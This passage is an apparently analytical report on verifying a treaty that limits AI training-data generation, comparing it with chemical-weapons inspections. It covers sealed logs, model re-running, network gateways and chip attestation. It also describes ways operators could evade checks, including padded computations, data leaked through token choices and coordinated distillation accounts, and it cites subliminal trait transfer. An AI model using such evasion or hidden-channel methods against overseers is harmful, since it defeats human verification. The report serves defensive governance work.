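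Defenders of routine inspections can argue that inspectors find little at declared plants partly because the visits deter cheating there. Without inspections, a state could make a precursor in an ordinary factory, with trained staff, existing suppliers and a plausible reason for every delivery. The chance of a visit pushes the state towards a separate, hidden site, which costs more and gives intelligence agencies more to notice. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because a programme that a government decided not to start leaves no record. Inspectors would report zero uncertainties in a year if inspections deterred everyone, if nobody wanted to cheat, or if the cheating happened elsewhere.

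The effect of inspections on record-keeping is easier to see. Every declared British site has to keep records that would satisfy an inspector, though most will go many years without a visit. A manager who wanted to divert a chemical would have to falsify those records and rely on the colleagues who handle them to stay silent. An AI agreement could get some of the same benefit by requiring usage logs, even if inspectors rarely read them.

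The OPCW plans to increase its industry inspections to the pre-pandemic rate. It carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. If OCPFs kept their 2024 share of inspections, a return to 241 would raise an OCPF's yearly chance of being inspected from 3.1 to about 3.7 per cent.

In March 2026 the Director-General warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that planned operations would have to stop from 1 December unless the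 arrears were paid, and that the Secretariat would review its plans for 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作*, 2026). A general halt would presumably include industry inspections, so no plant would be inspected while it lasted.

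## Checking a data centre's declared output

Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare its declared production with the raw materials it bought, the readings on its flow meters and, occasionally, a sample from a pipe. A data centre that generates text uses up almost nothing except electricity, and inspectors could learn little about its total output from a sample of the text. To check a declared number of tokens, they would have to start with how many chips the data centre has and how fast they can work.

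### A ceiling from the number of chips

To produce one token, a language model uses each of its active parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. The active parameters are those it uses for that particular token, since many large models leave most of theirs idle at each step. A model with *N* active parameters therefore needs about 2*N* operations per token, which gives a ceiling on output:

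tokens per second = chips × useful operations per chip per second ÷ 2*N*

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and runs a model with 100 billion active parameters.

- Operations per token: 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>.
- Per chip: 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 1,500 tokens a second.
- All chips: 15 million tokens a second, or about 1.3 trillion a day.

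At that speed, the 32 billion tokens estimated for the Claude case would take about 36 minutes.

Over a 30-day month, the ceiling is about 39 trillion tokens. A 1 per cent error in an inspector's estimate of the month's total would be about 390 billion tokens, twelve times the size of the Claude collection. At the invented thiodiglycol plant, a 1 per cent error was much smaller than the missing 5 tonnes. The operator's own counter may be exact, but the inspector needs an estimate that does not depend on it.

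The formula also leaves out several things that affect real output, including the time a chip takes to fetch the parameters from its memory before calculating with them. If each parameter takes up one byte and the chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, it can read 100 billion parameters only 33 times a second. Serving one user at a time, it would write 33 tokens a second instead of 1,500. Operators increase output by batching, which means fetching the parameters once and using them to write a token for each of many users. The chip would have to serve about 45 users at once to reach 1,500 tokens a second.

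Real services fall short of the formula's figure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a reported rate of about 14,800 tokens a second for DeepSeek's eight-chip servers, or 1,850 per chip. The models they run have 37 billion active parameters, for which the formula gives about 4,050 tokens a second per chip at the chip speed assumed here.

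Prompts use capacity too, because the model has to process every token it reads. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the average request has 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer (Cankaya 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). With that mix, the invented data centre could generate at most 130 billion tokens a day, a tenth of the ceiling. But someone generating a training set from short questions could use nearly all the capacity for answers.

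Long texts also take extra computation, which 2*N* omits, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Cankaya estimates that this extra computation equals the rest of the calculation once the number of tokens is about three times the model's width, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. For a width of 10,000, that happens at around 30,000 tokens.

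The ceiling can expose an operator that declares more tokens than its chips could have generated, but an operator hiding output would declare fewer than it generated. If the hypothetical data centre declared 1 trillion tokens a day, its chips could have generated another 300 billion, and the operator could attribute the difference to long prompts or low demand at night.

### Accounting for chip-hours

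Proposals for detecting secret training try to close this gap by accounting for what every chip did. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets an agency check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. In a version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the operator proves what each job was without revealing its contents, and the operations in all the jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity.

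This could work for large training runs. On the invented data centre's chips, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the draft treaty described earlier, would take about 930,000 chip-hours, or 13 per cent of the 7.2 million available in a month. But generating the 32 billion tokens would take about 5,900 chip-hours, or 0.08 per cent. To be sure of noticing them, an agency would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the chips' time.

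Physical measurements are unlikely to be that precise. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how to oversee work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They propose looking for signs of undeclared work with power meters and other sensors. Such signs include declared jobs that run too slowly and chips that draw more power than those jobs need. But a chip may run at anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its top speed, depending on the job, and there is no simple way to calculate its number of operations from its power use. They conclude that these methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared work. An agreement on data generation could not tolerate this, because generating the data takes only a small share of a data centre's computation.

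An operator could also declare work it never did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this: claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, submitting code padded with calculations that the chips skipped, and declaring answers that could have been predicted by a method that needs less computation. Each would free chips for other work. An agency could search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but the padded code would probably be the hardest to detect.

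Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups cannot combine for a large training run but can still answer users' questions. This is one of the more practical ideas for controlling training, but it would not help check a data centre's declared output, because the limit is designed to permit work such as generating a data set.

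### Four ways to check the records

An agency could check the operator's records of the chips' work instead of measuring that work from outside. The four methods below differ in what the agency has to trust.

| Check | What the agency must trust | What a pass shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | The mathematics of the seal | The operator has not changed its records since sealing them | Standard technology |
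| Re-running a sample | A copy of the model and secure computers to run it on | The declared model wrote the sampled answers | Open-source code and laboratory tests |
| Traffic fingerprints | That data has no other way out of the building | The records match what crossed the boundary | A design, not yet built |
| Signatures from the chips | The chip's design and its secret key | This chip ran this model on this prompt | Partial products with known weaknesses |

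### Sealing the logs

For each exchange, the operator writes a log entry with the time, account, model, prompt, answer and token count. It computes the entry's hash, the kind of short fingerprint described earlier for data sets, and sends the hash to the agency the same day, but keeps the entry. Months later, the agency picks a hash and asks for the matching entry. If the operator has changed even one digit since sending the hash, the entry will produce a different one.

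The agency would need little storage. At the OpenRouter average of 6,000 tokens per exchange, the hypothetical data centre could handle about 216 million exchanges a day. Storing a standard 32-byte hash of each would take about 7 gigabytes a day.

A data centre operator that has sealed its logs can't rewrite them before an inspection, however much notice it gets. Chemical inspections have no equivalent safeguard. A plant given five days' notice can use that time to rewrite its records, and inspectors can only hope that copies held by its suppliers and customers reveal the changes.

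However, the operator can seal a false entry or leave an exchange out altogether. Re-running addresses the first problem, and monitoring the data centre's traffic is an attempt to solve the second.

### Re-running a sample

The agency could give the logged prompt to a copy of the declared model and see whether it produces the same answer. Often it does not, even when everyone is honest, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off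 and gave 80 different answers.

The method tolerates small differences. Models normally use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and a computer generates those numbers from a starting number called a seed. The operator logs the seed with the prompt and answer. The verifier feeds the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which in practice handles three to five times as many tokens a second as generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier works out which token the seed should have produced and scores how far the logged token departs from it. It then combines the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs.

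In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With a few hundred tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a version compressed to four bits per parameter. This matters for a declaration because an operator that secretly used a compressed model would need less computing power, which would free chips for undeclared work.

The results were less clear when an honest operator might be using either of two types of chip. For one of the models tested, the extra variation made a slight change in the randomness setting hard to detect. The method requires no extra computing by the operator, and the code is public.

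The shared seed also closes a loophole in some earlier schemes, which compare only the model's internal values. Matching values show that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have its unreleased A-8 model write a data set, run the text through the older A-7, and log A-7's internal values. A re-run of A-7 would match those values perfectly, but it could expose the switch if it also checked the tokens, because they would not match A-7's choices under the logged seed.

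Cankaya goes further and aims for identical results, down to the last bit. In tests on Nvidia chips with widely used software, repeated runs gave exactly the same numbers as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's parameters
- the way the operator had divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per step. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. When results are exact, the verifier no longer needs a statistical threshold, because any difference is a failure.

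Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. For one part of a small model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values without an error. An agency could then check an operator's work without buying the same chips or trusting their maker. The program does not yet cover the design that most leading models use, in which many parameters stay idle at each step. However, repeated runs of several such models on real chips gave matching results.

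Sampling keeps the work small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the agency re-runs *k* of them, picked at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 3,200 samples, the agency has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand. If the operator of the invented data centre had falsified the records for 32 billion of the month's tokens, the chance would be about 93 per cent. The agency would need about 390,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding something the size of the *s1* data, which is about 300 million tokens, including the discarded ones.

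Re-running the exchanges would take little computing. At the assumed speed, one of the data centre's chips could re-run 3,200 exchanges in under four hours and 390,000 in about 18 days. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 a day without AI chips would need tens to hundreds of ordinary processors. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues was more pessimistic, estimating that imitating AI chips would take around 10,000 times as much computing. An agency could avoid this extra computing by buying a few chips of the operator's type, if it was willing to trust them.

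AI output would be much easier to inspect than chemicals. The OPCW flies inspection teams to about 3 per cent of OCPFs each year, while an agency could draw thousands of records from every large provider each month.

Re-running a logged computation tests only whether it matches the record. Suppose a log entry reads "A-7, customer account 5512, 2,000 tokens" and model A-7 did write 2,000 tokens of algebra for that account. The entry passes whether the account belongs to a schoolchild or to a shell company collecting training data.

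### What sampling would mean for users

Inspectors at a chemical plant read invoices and stock cards, but a random sample of 390,000 chatbot exchanges would include medical questions, unpublished code and messages about people's marriages. The agency could not exempt such exchanges from sampling, because an operator that knew which kinds were exempt could hide false records among them.

Inspectors could check the output without reading any of it. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the agency provides and physically secures. The operator supervises its use and controls everything that leaves it, so only a result such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. This would also protect the model's parameters, which a company would be at least as reluctant to hand over as its users' messages. Scher and Thiergart call the shared infrastructure "a tall order", and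 nobody has yet built such a cluster for a treaty.

Customers could also do the checking. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design in which the provider records a model's internal values at several points in the calculation, and the customer recomputes a chosen part inside a protected area of a processor. A hospital could check its own exchanges with the model without showing them to anyone else. But this would not address the main worry, which is a company generating data for itself, because there would be no outside customer to do the checking.

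A zero-knowledge proof can, in principle, show that a computation was correct without revealing its input, but producing one for a language model is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days of preparation and another 18 days to produce the proof.

Storing the logs creates a risk even if the agency never looks at them. To answer a request months later, the operator must keep every prompt and answer, including those its users have deleted. That archive might interest thieves or domestic police more than arms inspectors. Keeping the logs for less time would reduce the risk but give the agency less time to request them. If declarations were due 30 days after each quarter ended, the operator would have to keep records from the start of the quarter for at least four months.

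A hash cannot be reversed, but the agency could discover the text behind it by hashing likely texts until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could recover a meaningful passage of up to about seven tokens in a month, so they recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, the United States kept inspectors at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty of them lived there for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They did not need to know everything that happened inside, because a missile could not leave unnoticed.

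Cankaya and colleagues propose something similar for a data centre, with devices on the network cables at its boundary.

1. All traffic in and out passes through a gateway. Part of the gateway overwrites technical fields in each packet of data, such as port numbers, that could carry a hidden message. The replacements are random numbers to which the operator and the agency both contribute, so neither can choose them.
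2. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
3. A processor computes a hash for each group of packets and sends it to the agency over a separate optical fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so it can confirm that the agency receives only hashes.
4. The operator stores the traffic itself. When the agency picks a hash, the operator sends the prompts and answers behind it to a secure facility. The facility re-runs the model, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hash.

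The two sides do not have to trust the same processor, because each can monitor the other's equipment through the splitters. But both must trust that the building has no route around the gateway, such as a hidden cable, a radio transmitter or someone carrying a drive in a pocket. The drive is a far bigger problem here than at Votkinsk because it can hold the entire 32-billion-token set.

The agency could use the gateway to catch an operator that left exchanges out of its logs. Every answer sent to a customer would have a hash, and the agency could ask for the matching log entry.

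For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the paper calculates that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Nearly all of the stored data would be packaging, because the paper assumes that each token is sent separately in a 200-byte wrapper. Better data management could cut the total by several orders of magnitude. The components are already on sale, and stock exchanges and armed forces use similar ones. The paper expects that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the complete system still needs testing.

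Some data could still get out inside the answers. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, an operator can choose between nearly equal tokens and encode data in the choices. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the invented data centre, that is 1.5 million bits a second. The 32-billion-token set, at 128 gigabytes, would take about eight days to leak, and the 20 megabytes of *s1* would take less than two minutes. Re-running with exact results, as in Cankaya's experiments, could largely close this channel.

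The gateway also records nothing about data that stays in the building, so it would miss a training set that a company generated in one hall and trained on in the next. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device makes it hard to export the results of hidden work but does not directly prevent the work. They suggest adding taps to the internal network.

### Signatures from the chips

In principle, the chips could produce the most direct evidence. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each job, confirming that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. These chips start only with approved software and sign with a secret key that the operator cannot read. If the software also prevented the operator from skipping or deleting certificates, the record would be complete, whereas a voluntary log could have gaps.

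Some of the technology for these checks exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced chips with protected computing areas, and a developer released a limited certificate system as open-source software in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted protected computing to test AI models confidentially.

The operator owns the chips, so it has every opportunity to attack their protections. Researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. An operator that extracted one key could sign any certificate it liked. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. The parties to an agreement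 could wait for operators to replace old chips with more secure ones in the ordinary course of business, but they would need other checks in the meantime.

### Declaring capacity instead

An agreement could avoid much of this by asking operators to declare their facilities rather than their output. A declaration would list the data centre's address, owner, power supply, and the number and type of its chips, all of which an inspector can see or count. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

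The chemical precedent is the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), which the treaty covers because of what it could make. The analogy is imperfect because the amount a plant actually made, rather than its capacity, determines whether it must be declared. Capacity would be a better trigger for data centres, because an idle one can be running at full speed within hours.

Capacity declarations would not compromise users' privacy, and the figures would change only when an operator installed or removed equipment. The declarations would reveal the locations of data centres, which governments may consider sensitive. But as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost at most about as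 much as states already accept for nuclear inspections.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system that relies mainly on signs of this kind, in three layers:

- **A monitoring network** would continuously collect data on electricity use, exports of chips and patterns of traffic to AI services, along with whatever operators chose to share.
- **On-site inspections** would follow when the network showed an anomaly or a member state asked for one. The largest facilities would also get routine visits.
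- **Automatic challenges** would let certain anomalies trigger an inspection without a government having to accuse another.

The third layer responds to the history of challenge inspections, which, according to the paper, states tend not to request when the suspect has a powerful ally. The paper favours remote monitoring because, under past treaties, international inspectorates used it eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

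Counting chips would also need fewer specialists than re-running models. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An agency paying inspectors' salaries would struggle to hire many people who could find padding in an AI company's code.

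The proposal's weakness here is that an operator can generate a training set without causing an anomaly. If demand in the invented data centre falls at night, the operator can generate 32 billion tokens in 36 minutes of spare capacity and use no more electricity than on a busy afternoon. Traffic patterns would not change either if the data stayed inside the centre.

A capacity threshold would also exempt some sites that could do harm. At 1,500 tokens a second per chip, a single server with eight chips could generate the whole set in about a month. An agreement that exempted facilities with fewer than a thousand chips would exempt a facility with more than a hundred such servers.

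However, the server would need a copy of a strong model, and companies guard those closely. The OCPF threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. An AI agreement could similarly set a high threshold for ordinary data centres and a very low one for any site that holds the parameters of one of the strongest models. The sites under the low threshold would be the ones where sealed logs and re-running were worth the effort. Agencies have expanded from a narrow start before. Baker notes that nuclear inspections first covered only research reactors and later all of a state's nuclear facilities.

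The objection that an agency cannot infer purpose from capacity would still stand. Anthropic notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A teacher model could use the same chips and power, and produce the same number of tokens, for such a product as for a restricted project. To distinguish the two, an agency would have to examine the text or find out who requested it and how they used it.

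## Telling training data from ordinary output

When OPCW inspectors take a sample, a laboratory can at least identify the substance. In 2024 Ukraine asked for help with an incident in its Dnipropetrovsk region that reportedly involved a toxic chemical. According to the OPCW, two of its designated laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected.

A laboratory usually makes this kind of identification with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Each compound produces a characteristic pattern that chemists can look up. The OPCW's reference database held 4,711 mass-spectrometry entries at the end of 2024.

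Identifying the CS did not show who had released it or why. The treaty lets police use tear gas for riot control but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, so inspectors have to infer its purpose from other evidence. This includes sales records, the amount in stock and the design of the plant, such as whether a supposed ink factory has equipment for filling artillery shells.

An inspector with a sample of generated text can't complete even the first step, matching it against a reference database. No database could have an entry for "training data", because a text becomes training data only when someone trains a model on it.

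### Why the same text can serve both ends

The same output from an AI model can serve different purposes. Algebra solutions, for example, could go to a schoolchild or into a training set.

Thiodiglycol is fungible in this sense too, since the same drum can supply an ink maker or a weapons programme. But very few substances in a chemical works are precursors of mustard gas, so identifying one greatly narrows an inspector's search. By contrast, nearly any competent answer from a strong model has some value for training, so identifying a text as a strong model's work would rule out almost none of the service's output.

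The purpose of a text can also change after it is generated. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with AI models as a route that is hard to detect. For example, a developer might buy and train on a conversation in which an ordinary customer asked a model to fix a fault in a program. The provider's record of the request would still be accurate, but it would not show the later use.

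Some output is more useful for training than the rest, which gives an inspector a small clue. Anthropic compared student models trained on the full reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 with others trained on summaries of it. The first group scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults, and the second scored 71.8 per cent, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, and the full reasoning generally gave better results there too, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

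These results support putting reasoning traces in a stricter category than chat, as the invented AI lists did, but they don't show that other output is harmless. The 8.6-point gap measures what full reasoning added beyond summaries, which may themselves have taught the students a good deal.

Reading the text more closely may not help an inspector either. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. An inspector would have seen nothing about owls in that data set, but a second model trained on it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models.

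### The campaigns that providers reported in 2026

It might be possible to infer a text's purpose from the way someone asked for it, if the text itself isn't enough. AI companies published an unusual amount of evidence about this in 2026 because they believed that competitors were distilling their models without permission.

The estimate of 32 billion tokens is based on the accusations Anthropic published in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lawfare reported that Anthropic then sent American lawmakers a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

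The September figures were much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, a period that overlaps with the June count. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) puts Anthropic's total for five campaigns at nearly 200 million. At the 2,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, that would be about 400 billion tokens, as much as all of Phi-4's synthetic data. A single customer who bought all of it would still have been below a threshold of a trillion tokens a year.

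Other providers reported smaller numbers. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). OpenAI's case, published on 30 September, was smaller still at first. The company noticed low-level activity on 1 July and then, on 24 and 25 July, 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a common pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the operation, it counted 15,000 suspicious users (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

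| Activity | Accounts or users | Exchanges or prompts | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, Claude, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in all |
| Alibaba, Claude, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 in 45 days |
| Alibaba, Claude, busiest day from May to July | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 in a day |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 in two days |

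No per-account usage limit would suit all these cases. In the activity that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the average account went from about 26 exchanges a day in the spring count to about 860 on the busiest day. The second figure is more than a person would type, but ordinary for a company whose software calls the model. Each user in OpenAI's case sent two prompts a day, fewer than many ordinary users send.

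Sixteen thousand prompts could still matter. OpenAI believed the operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, which customers do not see. If every prompt had produced a usable trace, two days of prompts would have supplied sixteen times as many traces as *s1* used for training.

### What gave the campaigns away

In an example Anthropic gives of the prompts it saw in bulk, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data with complete reasoning. An ordinary user, such as a management consultant, could have written this prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all concerning the same narrow skill.

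The other signals described in February also came from comparing requests or accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic rose and fell together. Their prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model was unusual, since an ordinary business would probably have tested the model before changing its software.

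Three American agencies recommended similar signals in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises providers to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, personal subscriptions with the throughput of a large business, and heavy use for the subscription type. It names six companies: the three from February plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they extracted billions of tokens from American models and spread their requests across the providers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers, some of which automatically obscure who the user is.

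Volume matters to these signals only in relation to other facts, such as the type of customer and the age of the account. A million tokens a day is unremarkable for a bank but odd for a student subscription opened that morning.

Even a small error rate in a classifier, a program that sorts requests, can matter at this scale. 许 reports that the classifier Anthropic uses against attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. If a service handled a billion exchanges a day, a classifier that caught every distillation request and wrongly flagged exactly 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag about a million innocent exchanges a day.

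- With 3 million distillation requests a day, as on the busiest day for Claude, 3 in 4 flags would be correct.
- With 8,000 a day, as in OpenAI's case in late July, fewer than 1 in 100 would be.

Judging requests one at a time is nearly useless for detecting small campaigns, even when the judgements are very accurate, so a provider needs to find the links between accounts. Distillers try to hide these links. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security.

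### How far the figures can be trusted

All of these numbers come from companies that regard the accused as rivals, or from those companies' government. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is fairly specific evidence about who was behind the accounts, although Anthropic did not publish the underlying data.

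Anthropic's post does not explain how the company counted the 16 million exchanges. The figure would be too high if it included ordinary requests from accounts that were also used for distillation, and too low if Anthropic failed to detect some of the accounts involved.

OpenAI gave less support for its attribution. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity and that it did not know whether the rest was connected. According to Johnson's CyberScoop article, OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and declined to share more "for security reasons". CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

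The agencies' advisory contains a mistake that an accused company could easily point to. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, so either the period or the list must be wrong. The mistake weakens the details as evidence, though it does not refute the main accusation.

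China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Martindale reports that China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

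The two sides hardly disagree about the technique itself. Anthropic and the agencies both call distillation legitimate in general and object to its use without the provider's permission. An arms control agreement would need its own definition of what is forbidden, because breaking a company's terms of service is different from breaking a treaty. It would also need a way for an accused state to see and answer the evidence, which is difficult when a provider has understandable reasons for keeping its detection methods secret.

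### What the providers did about it

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to 许, the methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

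The percentage refers to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them. A developer collecting finished answers might be affected much less. A provider also cannot measure how much is taken by distillers it has not recognised, so the true reduction could be smaller. Even 1 per cent of a large collection may be enough for some purposes. For a collection of 32 billion tokens, that is 320 million, slightly more than the *s1* researchers generated in total.

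Anthropic said the measures meant refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic and giving up meaningful revenue. 许 also reports Anthropic's view that companies in the industry often have an incentive not to take such measures, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has been removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, sometimes a whole network at once.

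### What this means for a declaration

Neither a yearly total nor the large-recipient field in the draft generation declaration would have exposed these campaigns.

Providers could instead report suspicious patterns, much as banks report suspicious payments to the authorities. A report might give the number of linked accounts, the period, the models involved and an estimate of the tokens delivered. The National Authority could then compare reports from several providers. A government could add most here, because a campaign that spreads its requests over four companies may look minor to each of them. The three agencies recommend this kind of comparison across providers, cloud platforms and resellers, though as voluntary sharing. OpenAI has passed information to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

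The duty would have to offset the incentive that Anthropic describes. A provider that looks less carefully finds fewer distillers, files fewer reports and keeps more revenue. An agency could test detection, for instance by opening a few hundred linked accounts and counting how many the provider reports. The OPCW can't test chemical plants this way, because it can't secretly buy thiodiglycol from a plant to see whether the operator notices.

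### Marks that survive training

A different kind of evidence comes from the trained model. A provider can watermark its text with a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but that anyone with the secret key can detect. In a common design, the key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the model's vocabulary is "green" and which is "red" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens.

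Unmarked text should be about half green. If a passage has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the detector calculates how far *g* is from half, measured in standard deviations:

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2)

If 560 of 1,000 tokens are green, *z* is 60 ÷ 15.8, or about 3.8. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 10,000 times.

Google already uses a more elaborate design called SynthID-Text. Dathathri and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Watermarking the output of a very large service is therefore feasible.

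A student model can pick up its teacher's bias, which is useful to an inspector. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called this "radioactivity" in a 2024 paper, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. With access to the suspect model's parameters, they could detect training on watermarked text even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The chance of such a result without that training was below one in 100,000.

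Testers can detect a faint trace because they can collect as much text from the student as they like. Suppose a student writes 51 per cent green tokens instead of 50. By the formula, a tester would need about 45,000 tokens to reach the one-in-100,000 level, which would cost less than a dollar at the price used earlier for Gemini 4 Neon, and about 68,000 to reach one in 10 million. The stricter level would be worthwhile for an agency that tested a thousand models against a hundred keys, because it would expect one false alarm at the weaker level. These figures assume that the tester leaves out repeated phrases, since including them would mean counting the same accident many times.

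A bias a tenth as strong would take a hundred times as much text to detect. Its strength depends partly on the share of marked text in the student's training data. The estimated 32 billion tokens would be 0.3 per cent of a training set of 10 trillion, well below the 5 per cent that Sander and colleagues tested. But the whole training set may be the wrong comparison, because developers usually use distilled data in a short final stage of training, where its share is far higher.

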